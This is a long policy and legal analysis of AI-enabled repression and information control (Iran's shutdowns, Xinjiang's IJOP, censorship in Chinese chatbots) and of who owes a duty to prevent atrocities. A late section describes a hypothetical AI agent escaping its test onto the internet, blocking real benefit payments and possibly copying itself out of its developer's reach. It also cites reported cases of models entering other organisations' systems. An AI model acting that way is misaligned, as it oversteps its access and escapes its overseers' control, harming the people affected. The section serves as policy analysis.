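In a shutdown, officials order network operators to disconnect a region or a whole country. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, from the outage-measurement project IODA, traces how Iran's government refined this method. In November 2019, Iranian operators disconnected most of the country from the global internet, mainly by withdrawing the routing announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. In 2022 they cut only mobile networks, at night, which did less damage to business. In June 2025, during a war with Israel, they blocked foreign traffic but let approved users through. A later shutdown began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) reports that it was still in force in late April, when the government was offering "Internet Pro", a service with unfiltered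 access for officials and authorised businesses. AI adds little to any of this, because a ministry needs only a few cooperative operators and a list of approved users.

Filtering leaves people connected but blocks particular sites, apps or words. During protests in Togo in 2025, the authorities blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram and YouTube, and slowed the whole internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for two months (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*). People often get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where their traffic is going. Machine learning can help censors recognise VPN traffic by its pattern, even when they cannot read it.

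Automated censorship removes what people write. China makes technology companies responsible for deleting forbidden content from their own platforms and can fine or close those that fail. A language model can classify posts by meaning, so it can catch jokes, euphemisms and pictures that a list of banned words misses. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a 2025 government campaign during which companies improved their "semantic recognition" to block political content more accurately. Better accuracy also lets a censor leave harmless posts alone, so fewer users notice the censorship.

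Surveillance can silence people even when no posts are deleted. After Myanmar's military seized power in 2021, it arrested growing numbers of people for political posts on Facebook, and the share of posts that were political fell. Fertig, in *Technology of liberation or control*, thinks self-censorship likely explains the fall. Security services once needed informers to learn what people said in private, but AI can search millions of messages and camera images for the few that interest the police. People who know this may censor themselves even if nobody is reading their messages.

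Only the last method depends entirely on AI. A chatbot can refuse a political question, leave out the important part of the answer, or repeat the government's version as fact. Unlike a blocked website, a smooth but incomplete answer does not show the user that something is missing.

### Xinjiang

The best-documented use of data analysis in mass repression is in Xinjiang, north-western China, where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. The police there use a program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained the mobile app that officials use to communicate with it and reverse-engineered the app.

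The IJOP gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits to people's homes. It looks for behaviour that its designers considered suspicious, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding the front door, or having WhatsApp or a VPN on a phone. Many of the rules visible in the app were simple. For example, if someone was driving a car registered to another person, the app prompted officials to investigate. The program sends the names of people it flags to officials, who question them and decide what to do with them. Human Rights Watch found that officials sent some of these people to "political education" camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people.

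Leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 show that the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in part of southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to the camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

A separate leak, from Aksu prefecture, lists more than 2,000 detainees whom the IJOP had apparently flagged. Officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps, according to a Human Rights Watch release carried by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. The South China Morning Post reports that the stated reasons for detention included being "born after the 1980s" and having "complex social ties". Criteria this broad could justify detaining almost anyone. The leaks do not show how many people officials would have detained without the program.

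In August 2022, the UN human rights office published its own assessment, based on official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people, most of them former detainees. It concluded that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups, together with wider restrictions on their rights, may constitute crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejected this and described the camps as vocational training centres set up to counter terrorism. In October, the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the assessment.

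The office wrote "may" because it is not a court, but the facts it described fit the crime of persecution well. Officials singled out people from particular ethnic and religious groups, and the mass detentions provide the required link to another crime. The surveillance mattered chiefly because officials used it to decide whom to detain.

### Iran in January 2026

Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began on December 28, 2025, and spread to all 31 provinces. Security forces were killing people well before the blackout. The UN's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) cites a human rights organisation's count of at least 28 protesters and bystanders killed by January 3, and UN News (2026) put the reported deaths at more than 40 by January 7.

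At 8 p.m. on January 8, 2026, the Iranian authorities cut off the internet, mobile calls and landline calls. IODA found that only about 3 percent of the networks it probes still responded. Even Iran's domestic network, which had stayed up during the war the previous June, went down. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026) dates the near-total blackout to January 8–17, after which the authorities restored access selectively. The country was largely cut off from the global internet for nearly 20 days.

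The mission received credible reports that violence rose sharply soon after the cut-off, as millions of people protested. The next day, Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses in Tehran and the nearby cities of Karaj and Fardis said security forces fired rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns at crowds. A forensic doctor said on state media that more than 900 bodies had reached one morgue south of Tehran between January 8 and 11.

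The government put the death toll at 3,117, including members of the security forces and 690 people it called rioters. A human rights organisation that the mission considers credible estimated more than 7,000 deaths, including up to 6,500 protesters. In mid-February, the organisation was investigating over 11,730 further cases. A police commander denied that the police had used firearms. The government accused protesters of burning mosques, banks and ambulances, and the mission saw footage of some people burning vehicles and storming a mosque.

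There is strong evidence that the blackout concealed the killings. The mission concluded that it did, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the shutdown had severely hampered its efforts to corroborate the killings. The mission also found signs that officials hid deaths in other ways, such as by pressing families to say that "terrorists" had killed their relatives.

It is harder to show that the blackout increased the number of deaths. The crowds grew on the same evening, so officials may have ordered the shutdown and the shooting separately, in response to the same protests. But people without phone service could not call their neighbours to warn them where troops were firing. Only internal orders or testimony from officials could show whether the two decisions were part of one plan, and Iran has not let the investigators into the country.

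The mission described its findings on these protests as preliminary. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran’s Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026), it wrote that repression in Iran included violations that may amount to crimes against humanity. Hengaw (2026), a human rights group, concluded that the killings, mass detentions and shutdown did amount to such crimes.

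### How common shutdowns are

Rosson and Anthonio, writing for the digital rights group Access Now, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest total since their records began in 2016. Myanmar (95) and India (65) accounted for just over half. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, followed by protests and political instability, with 64. Eleven were meant to prevent cheating in exams.

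Shutdowns appear shorter in a second count, the Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*. It recorded 916 shutdowns in 61 countries over seven years, 70.8 percent of which lasted a day or less. Such totals depend heavily on counting rules. Access Now includes blocks on single platforms, some lasting years, and counts all disruptions in an exam period as one shutdown, so 52 disruptions in Iraq appear as six.

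Seventy of the shutdowns in 2025, or 22 percent, coincided with grave abuses such as murder, torture or apparent war crimes. Access Now requires evidence that the abuses took place in the same area and period, but not that the shutdown contributed to them. The true share may be higher, since abuses are harder to discover when people can't send videos. But a lost connection alone is weak evidence of an atrocity. It is much stronger evidence if the government has just moved troops into the area or its forces have already started shooting.

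### Whether shutdowns enable violence

The effects of internet shutdowns are difficult to isolate because governments do not choose their time and place at random. GNET's *Manipulating Access to Communication Technology* (2022), a study of terrorist violence, acknowledges this problem. For example, an army may cut the internet before an offensive, and deaths would then rise during the shutdown even if the shutdown itself made no difference.

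In a CPH Tech Policy Brief on her 2023 book, the political scientist Anita Gohdes reports that nationwide internet shutdowns in the early years of Syria's civil war tended to accompany concerted government offensives. She compared daily killings during a shutdown with those in the weeks before and after. The United States may have accidentally caused one outage, in late 2012, according to the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, but Gohdes told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that this case did not seem to account for her results.

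*Repression Technology* (Gohdes, 2020) also found that the Syrian government's violence was more targeted where people had internet access, which allowed the government to monitor them, and more indiscriminate where it restricted access. Keeping a population online therefore does not guarantee its safety. These associations are strong and consistent with the government using shutdowns as part of its military plans, but we cannot tell from them how many of the victims would have lived if the network had stayed on.

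Fertig's study of Myanmar comes closer to a causal estimate. Six weeks after the 2021 coup, the military blocked mobile data across the country, but this changed little in townships where few people had a usable signal. Fertig used difference-in-differences to compare how protests and violence changed in well-connected and poorly connected townships. For every additional 10,000 people with internet access, the shutdown reduced protests by a further 8 to 9 percent. He found no corresponding effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians.

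The comparison supports a causal claim if the townships would otherwise have followed similar trends. It would miss any increase in killing that was equally large everywhere, such as one caused by soldiers no longer fearing foreign cameras. Observers may also have missed more attacks where the shutdown hit hardest. The result therefore does not rule out that blackouts enable violence, but it does undermine the claim that they prevent it, which governments often use to justify them.

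### Facial recognition and protest in China

Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman asked in *AI-tocracy* (2023) whether AI surveillance helps a government prevent protest. They matched Chinese police contracts for facial recognition with news reports of local unrest, and found that local police bought more of the technology after unrest.

The economists used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduced protest, because people protest less when it rains and the police cannot control the rain. Weather that usually favours protest produced less of it where the police had already bought more facial recognition. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of cities, but the purchases were not random, and a city that buys cameras may also hire informers or make more arrests. News reports may also miss protests, especially where censorship is effective. The study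 suggests that AI helps to suppress protest, but it did not measure whether people stayed home out of fear or because the police had detained the organisers.

### Censorship and propaganda in language models

Since 2023, Chinese rules have required chatbot providers to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also require a security assessment before release for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while the others refused less than 3 percent of the time. Some answers were made up, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology.

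The gap was much smaller for less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker technology was not the main reason for it. But the Chinese models were also trained on different data, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave each AI model the same requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in another country and 28.5 percent of those set in a fictional place. One model gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user to official channels.

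The Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, but only 24 percent of requests to express support for one. This resembles what Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but deleted posts that could bring people together. The models restricted criticism more than those censors did, refusing 42 percent of requests that merely criticised a government. American models also refused more often when the setting was China, rejecting 23 percent of requests there and almost none elsewhere.

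Because nothing else in the request changed, the experiment shows that the Chinese setting caused the refusals, but not whether the models refused because of a law, a cautious company or their training data.

Counting refusals also misses answers that evade the request or leave out sensitive material. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23 percent of the political answers avoided the request without refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the Chinese model DeepSeek, which rarely refused outright but left sensitive material out of its answers. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia and found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic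 audience.

Governments can also influence models they do not regulate. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a public training collection matched state-coordinated media. They then trained an open model on more of this material. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. This experiment supports a causal claim about that model. They also compared 37 countries and found that models favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom, but this is only a correlation.

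None of these studies measured how the answers affected people. A user who gets a useless answer can try another chatbot, unless the government has blocked it, as China blocked ChatGPT in 2023. The harm is therefore likely to be greatest where controlled chatbots are combined with filtering.

### Three roles of information control

Information control may be the harm itself, a means of committing another crime, or a way to conceal a crime and delay rescue. A single communications blackout can be all three, but an assessor should assess each separately because the law treats them differently.

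When information control is itself the harm, human rights law is the main route for challenging it. Shutting down a country's internet to stop exam cheating, for example, is not a necessary restriction, because supervisors could collect the students' phones instead. Rosson and Anthonio report that in 2025 the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS declared a shutdown in Senegal unlawful. To count as persecution, the control would have to target a protected group, be severe and be connected with another crime.

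Officials used surveillance through the IJOP to choose whom to detain, which made information control a means of harming people. A shutdown can also be a means of harm if it stops people from escaping or defending themselves. In January 2025, soldiers cut phone and internet services in Tamu, a township in Myanmar, while the military was bombing nearby towns. Residents learned to run for shelter whenever the signal dropped. An official who orders a blackout to help troops kill civilians can share criminal responsibility for the deaths, but an engineer who carries out the order sincerely believing it will calm a riot generally does not.

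Someone who hides a killing afterwards has not participated in it unless they had agreed beforehand to help. But concealment can itself cause deaths by keeping rescuers away. When the authorities in the Democratic Republic of Congo shut down the internet in Goma in January 2025, during a rebel offensive, a UN official reported that aid work was "severely hindered". A shutdown can do this harm even if it is not meant to conceal anything. *How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon* (Schneier and Rosson, 2025) describes how the Taliban's two-day shutdown of Afghanistan's internet cut emergency communications for communities recovering from an earthquake.

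A government that disconnects its own emergency lines cannot easily claim under the *Osman* test that it did not know people were in danger. When a blackout occurs during killings, outsiders have reason to judge the risk from what they already know. By the evening of January 8, they had reports of more than 40 deaths in Iran and could see that phone service was down. If they had waited for a confirmed death toll before pressing for connections to be restored, the worst of the killing would have been over by the time they acted.

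### A week of blackout and ten years of filtering

Suppose two countries each have 50 million people. The first cuts all communications for a week while police shoot 2,000 protesters. The second blocks foreign news, opposition websites and posts about strikes for ten years, but its police kill nobody. Only the first country is a clear case for R2P, even though the second country's filtering lasts more than 500 times as long as the first country's shutdown.

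| Test | Week-long blackout during killings | Ten years of filtering without killings |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of information | Violation, because cutting off everyone is very hard to justify | Violation, because silencing critics is not a legitimate aim |
| Right to life | Violated by the shootings, and possibly by the loss of emergency calls | Engaged only if people die for lack of the blocked information |
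| Murder as a crime against humanity | Likely, if the shootings follow a state policy; the blackout can help to prove one | No |
| Persecution | Likely, if police target people for their politics | Unlikely without a targeted group and a connected crime |
| R2P | Applies because of the killings | Does not apply, though strict control of communication is a warning sign |

The hardest case is in the right-to-life row. According to *DeepSeek for healthcare*, Chinese authorities played down the spread of COVID-19 between people in early 2020 and restricted what health workers could share. Such censorship can contribute to many deaths even though nobody directly kills anyone. Officials who continue it knowing that people are dying as a result may violate the rights to life and health. Their conduct would be an atrocity crime only if they had the necessary intent and the crime's other elements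 were present.

A country that has long filtered the internet can also move to a complete blackout very quickly. Gohdes points out that Iran's connection to the global internet depends on two entities, so very few people can decide to cut it. An assessor examining a long-standing filter should therefore find out who could impose a complete blackout, and whether any company or court could refuse.

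## Deciding who must act

Often, the people who can stop a harm did not cause it. If a general organises attacks on a minority using a foreign company's chatbot that runs on computers in a third country, at least three governments and the company could act. The law on genocide has the most developed rule for deciding how much each government must do.

### Bosnia v Serbia

In July 1995, the Bosnian Serb army killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. Bosnia had already sued Serbia, which had given that army money and military support for years. In *Bosnia v Serbia*, the International Court of Justice (2007) held that Serbia had not committed the genocide, because the killers were neither its officials nor under its effective control. Serbia was not an accomplice either. An accomplice must know that the perpetrators intend to destroy a group, and the judges had no conclusive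 proof that Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men. But Serbia had violated its separate duty to prevent genocide, which works as follows:

- The duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state does not have to be certain.
- It is a duty of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to succeed.
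- It grows with the state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide. This depends on distance, on political and other links, and on what international law allows the state to do.
- A state breaches the duty only if genocide or a related act, such as an attempt, actually takes place, although it must start acting earlier.

A state can't defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. But the judges awarded Bosnia no compensation, because they could not say that Serbian action would have prevented the massacre.

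Serbia had closer ties to the killers at Srebrenica than any other party to the Genocide Convention. On July 14, during the killings, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Slobodan Milošević of his serious concern and pressed him to get aid agencies into the town. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, Serbia showed no sign of having taken any initiative to prevent the killings. The judges found Serbia's claim that it had been powerless hard to reconcile with its known influence.

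The judges declined to say whether states have a general duty to stop others from violating basic rules of international law. Some treaties, such as the Convention against Torture, contain their own duties of prevention. For most manipulation, economic coercion and information control, an assessor can use the questions about knowledge and influence, but has to find the duty itself in another body of law.

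### The Gambia v Myanmar

On November 19, 2026, the same court decided The Gambia's case against Myanmar over the military's 2017 operations against the Rohingya. It found Myanmar responsible for committing genocide by nine votes to six, its first such finding against a state, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The dissenting judges thought the majority had not ruled out other reasonable explanations for the violence.

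The judges confirmed the 2007 rule on prevention. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a state may not stay passive until a genocide is complete. Myanmar also broke this duty by failing to stop civilians who joined its forces in the attacks, so a government must restrain civilians as well as its own soldiers. The judges drew inferences more freely where Myanmar had withheld information, and a court could do the same if a government deleted a system's logs.

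Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the judges treated a coordinated Facebook network, which the military had organised to portray the Rohingya as a threat, as evidence of intent. The judges still rejected the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide. According to Davar's *בית הדין הבינלאומי לצדק בהאג*, they accepted that some posts encouraged violence, but did not find that the people who wrote them intended to destroy the group, or that readers understood them that way.

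The Gambia, thousands of miles from Myanmar, sued it under the Genocide Convention without having suffered any injury itself. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) explains that any party to the Convention may bring such a case, because all parties have an interest in the others' compliance. The Gambia also won an order for reparations to the Rohingya. But Myanmar was the only defendant, so the judges did not have to decide what its arms suppliers, or the country where Facebook is based, should have done. Enforcement is also uncertain, because the Security Council can act to enforce the court's judgments but, as Human Rights Watch points out, has never done so.

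### Applying the rule to AI

The state where the victims live nearly always has the first duty, under R2P's first pillar and human rights law. It runs the police and the benefits offices, can give orders to phone companies, and needs nobody's permission to help its own people. If that state is the perpetrator, it still has that duty, but the victims have to depend on others for protection.

A court in the state that hosts the computers could order a data centre to disconnect a customer within hours. But officials seldom know what customers are running, and they could not inspect everything without violating people's privacy. In practice, the host state's duty is likely to start when someone warns it, such as the data centre's operator, a UN investigator or another government.

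States that supply surveillance tools can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide or for helping another state break international law. Suppose a government approves the export of software that locates people by their phones, and reports later show that the buyer's police are using it to find and kill members of a minority. The exporting state must do what it can to stop this as soon as there is a serious risk of genocide. If its officials learn that the buyer intends to destroy the minority and they keep helping, the state may become an accomplice. For other violations, a customary rule makes a state responsible if it knowingly helps another state break international law. A private company's sale does not count as the state's own help, but an export licence or a government loan might.

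Software suppliers usually keep more influence over buyers after a sale than rifle suppliers do, because the buyers need updates, passwords and technical support. A government can order a company to withdraw these. Since 2021, EU law has required exporters to notify the authorities if they know that a cyber-surveillance product is meant for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The authorities then decide whether the export needs a licence. Rediff's *ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of Rohingya genocide, orders compensation* (2026) reports that after the judgment against Myanmar, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called on governments to stop transferring surveillance equipment as well as weapons.

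UN bodies have a different role because the Genocide Convention binds states, not the UN. A state may ask the Security Council or another UN organ to act, but the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that asking does not relieve the state of its own duty. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto action. The Human Rights Council cannot impose sanctions or authorise force, but it can appoint investigators, as it did for Myanmar and Iran. Once investigators publish a warning, governments can hardly claim they did not know of the risk. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which reviews evidence but has no power to inspect companies.

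### Whether a developer's home state owes more

Most of the leading AI developers are in a few countries, above all the United States and China. These countries arguably owe a heavier duty for the same reason that Serbia did. Their governments can inspect a developer, require safeguards, or order it to cut off a customer, which foreign governments usually cannot do. They may also learn of a danger early, since developers investigate misuse of their own models and can report it to officials.

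A home state cannot easily excuse inaction by citing its own legislation, such as a statute that shields technology companies from lawsuits. In *Bosnia v Serbia*, the judges measured a state's capacity by what international law permits, and under the law of treaties a state may not use domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. Human rights law does limit prevention, because a government may not silence lawful speech or search everyone's private messages to achieve it.

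The main argument against a heavier duty is that a state's influence over a developer does not give it influence over the killers. Milošević could speak to the Bosnian Serb leaders directly. The American government could make a company close a foreign general's account, but the general might switch to another chatbot the same afternoon. Under the 2007 judgment, a state must take measures that might contribute to prevention even if they would not have been enough. That partly answers the argument, but a measure that perpetrators can avoid so quickly contributes very little.

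A heavier duty could also cause harm. A government that had to prevent misuse everywhere would have a reason to monitor foreign users and a pretext to decide which political movements abroad could use its companies' products. People in other countries might find this hard to distinguish from information control.

Outside genocide law, experts disagree about how far a home state's duty extends. The official commentary on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights says that human rights law generally allows states to regulate what their companies do abroad but does not generally require them to. In 2017 the committee that monitors the covenant on economic and social rights took a stricter view, writing that states must take reasonable steps to prevent violations abroad by companies they can control. This interpretation is little help against the United States, which has not ratified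 that covenant.

The case for giving a developer's home state a heavier duty is convincing when there is a serious risk of genocide and the perpetrators rely on a service that the developer still runs. Having a famous AI company is not enough, because the state may neither know of the danger nor have a useful way to reduce it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. Neither the developer nor its government can take them back, so both have the most influence before release, when they are least likely to know which population will be in danger.

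### Companies and the UN Guiding Principles

The political scientist John Ruggie drafted the Guiding Principles as the UN's special representative on business and human rights. Under them, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company's responsibility applies wherever it operates, even if local law is weaker. This responsibility is not legally binding in itself, but legislators can make parts of it binding.

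What a company should do depends on how it is involved in the harm:

- A company may cause the harm itself. If a bank's software closes the accounts of people whose surnames are common in one minority, the bank should reopen the accounts and compensate the customers.
- It may contribute to harm by someone else. If a developer adapts a model so that a ministry can send hate messages, it should stop helping, press the ministry to stop, and share in compensating the victims.
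- The harm may be linked to its product without any contribution from the company. If the ministry breaks the developer's rules by writing the same messages through an ordinary subscription, the developer should use its influence to stop the harm, for instance by suspending the account. It does not have to pay compensation.

The UN human rights office has advised that a company that knows of a continuing harm and does too little about it could eventually be contributing to it. Complaints to a developer are therefore important evidence, much as warnings to a government are.

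The Guiding Principles call a company's ability to change someone else's conduct "leverage". A company with too little leverage should try to gain more, perhaps by acting with competitors. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, but only after assessing whether leaving would make things worse. Shutting down a messaging service, for example, may stop a rumour but also block warnings to the people the rumour endangers.

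Companies should look for these problems before anyone complains, through a process called human rights due diligence. They assess how their business affects people, act on what they find, check whether their measures work, and report publicly on those measures. Before selling a fraud-detection model to a welfare ministry, for example, a developer would ask whether claimants could appeal.

### Facebook in Myanmar

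The best-known test of these principles involved Facebook, which arrived in Myanmar in 2011 and became, for many people, the main way to use the internet. In 2018, UN investigators said that it had played a key role in spreading hate speech that fuelled the violence against the Rohingya (Taipei Times, 2021). In their written report, they called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". They also asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to real violence, so they did not treat the size of the effect as settled.

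In August 2018 Facebook removed Myanmar's army chief, Min Aung Hlaing, from its platform, along with other military accounts and pages. That November, after commissioning an outside assessment, it agreed that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Robertson reports that the company also acknowledged that the military had used its app against the Rohingya. But it did not accept legal responsibility for the genocide.

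The Gambia then asked an American court to make Facebook hand over posts it had deleted. The company refused, citing a US privacy law. Dawn reports that in September 2021 a judge in Washington, Zia Faruqui, ordered it to release them and wrote that withholding them would waste a chance to learn "how disinformation begat genocide". Another judge overturned the order that December.

Two Rohingya women also sued the company, now called Meta, for at least $150 billion on behalf of a larger group. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal judgment in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), they alleged that Meta had arranged for phones in Myanmar to come with Facebook already installed. They also alleged that its algorithm promoted angry posts because these kept people on the site, and that the likes and comments on such posts encouraged their writers to produce more. They said users could post in Burmese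 but could report a post only through an English interface. The judges dismissed the case before trial, so no court has tested these allegations.

The trial judge had found that the women sued too late, but in April 2026 the appeal judges dismissed the case under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 US law prevents courts from treating an online company as the publisher of what its users write. Under the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, that protection also covers choosing which posts to show people. The women argued that Myanmar's law should apply instead, but the judges found nothing in it that made social media companies liable as publishers. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objects that the appeal judges took up Section 230 on their own initiative and never said whether the trial judge had been right about the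 deadline.

All three judges thought their court had read Section 230 too broadly. Two would have let the claims against Meta proceed if earlier decisions had not bound them. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* reports that the third thought the law should not protect modern, personalised recommendation algorithms, which he distinguished from the older one in this case. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* reports that appeal courts disagree, and that one has allowed a claim against TikTok over its recommendations. The women asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear their case. Meta opposed this in June, according to Curley (2026) in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

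Meta's responsibility under the Guiding Principles does not depend on the lawsuit. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Meta had contributed to the harm through its algorithms and therefore owed the Rohingya a remedy. Meta had earlier refused refugees' request to fund a $1 million education project. If the allegations about its algorithm are true, Meta chose what to promote, so Amnesty's view is more persuasive than the view that the company merely owned a site where others posted.

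Hate speech can stay online even after a platform has been warned about it. Human Rights Myanmar monitored three platforms for hate speech for a year and assessed 232 posts on Facebook. DVB's *Meta’s moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026) reports that more than a third of the content the group flagged was still public a month later. The sample is too small and selective to show how common hate speech is, but it is good evidence of how Meta responds to a direct warning.

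An AI developer may have less legal protection than Meta, because Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, and a chatbot generates its own answers. If a chatbot produces a false story about a minority, the victims could argue that the developer provided it, though American courts have not settled the point.

### The present duties of AI developers

| Source | Who has the duty | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
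|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | All companies | Prevent and address harm to any human right | Nobody directly, though governments, investors and customers can apply pressure |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
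| EU Digital Services Act | The largest online platforms and search engines | Assess and reduce risks to rights, elections and public debate | The European Commission, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans; report critical incidents | State attorneys general, through civil penalties |
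| White House accord | Six American companies | Controls, internal checks, an outside auditor and board oversight | Nobody, because it is voluntary |

The two EU laws are the strongest of these for a population that faces manipulation or censorship, but they address risks within the Union. A developer could meet its duties under them without considering what its model might do in Myanmar. People elsewhere benefit if the company applies the same safeguards everywhere, but EU law does not guarantee that. A separate EU directive on corporate due diligence will apply to very large companies from 2029. It covers suppliers and distributors worldwide but generally not what customers do with a product, so it misses the main danger from AI.

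President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models for risks including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. Trump called the accord morally binding. Each company promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. All six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

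An outside auditor could be useful if it publishes its findings, since governments would then learn of dangers they cannot see themselves. But the risks named in the accord do not include manipulation, economic coercion or information control. A company could pass every audit while a ministry used the company's model to decide which citizens to cut off from their benefits. Nothing in the accord relieves the American government of its own duties, and a state that relies on voluntary promises has to check whether companies keep them.

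### A harm that nobody directed

Suppose a Canadian company tests an AI agent on computers in Iceland. The agent's task is to reduce fraud in a simulated payment system, but it gets onto the internet, enters a real system in Peru and blocks the benefits of 300,000 people. Nobody ordered or wanted this. Companies have already reported accidents that began this way. Infosecurity Magazine describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

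As with the faulty fraud-detection software, nobody had the intent that an atrocity crime requires, so R2P and the duty to prevent genocide do not apply. Human rights law can still require a state to protect the 300,000 people.

In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to protect people from mudslides, which killed at least eight in the Caucasus town of Tyrnauz in 2000. Experts had warned officials to repair the defences and set up observation posts, but the officials had done neither. No one caused the mudslides, but the officials knew of the danger and could have reduced it. A duty to protect depends on what a state knows and what it can do, so it can apply even when no one caused the danger.

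In the example, several actors have duties at the same time, and none may use another's inaction as an excuse. Peru must get money or food to its people, even before it knows who blocked the payments. The company caused the harm, so under the Guiding Principles it should stop the agent, hand over its records and compensate the victims. If it delays, Canada should order it to act, and Iceland can have the computers disconnected. Whoever can stop the agent fastest should do so first, because the families cannot wait for blame to be settled.

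An agent might also copy itself onto computers that its developer does not control. The developer would still have to share what it knows about the agent, but could no longer switch the agent off. Removing it would fall to the owners of the infected machines and to the governments that can order or help them to do so. The response would resemble that to a computer virus, for which governments already have emergency teams.

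A duty to protect people even when there is no culprit would not make governments liable for every malfunction, because it requires only due diligence. If nobody could have foreseen the accident, Canada did not break a duty by failing to prevent it, though it must still act once it knows about it. A second accident of the same kind would be much harder to excuse, especially if officials had not asked developers to change how they test their agents.

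Compensation is a separate problem, because a state's duty to protect people does not necessarily give them someone to sue. For products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, a new EU directive lets people claim for damage from defective software, including AI, without proving that the maker was careless. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a missed payment or a lost vote by itself. The Peruvian families would probably have to sue for ordinary negligence and show that the company had failed to take reasonable care.

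## Choosing a response and preventing its abuse

A duty to protect people does not give a government new powers. Under *Bosnia v Serbia*, even the duty to prevent genocide requires only what international law allows. Responses range from publishing evidence to going to war, and the legal conditions become stricter as the response becomes more forceful. A government should choose the mildest response likely to work in time, but it doesn't have to try every milder one first while people are dying.

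### Disclosure, regulation and practical help

The mildest response is to disclose what officials know. A government can name the fake accounts in a campaign, correct false polling dates, or give its evidence to the state whose people are in danger. It needs no special authority for this, though it may have to protect its sources.

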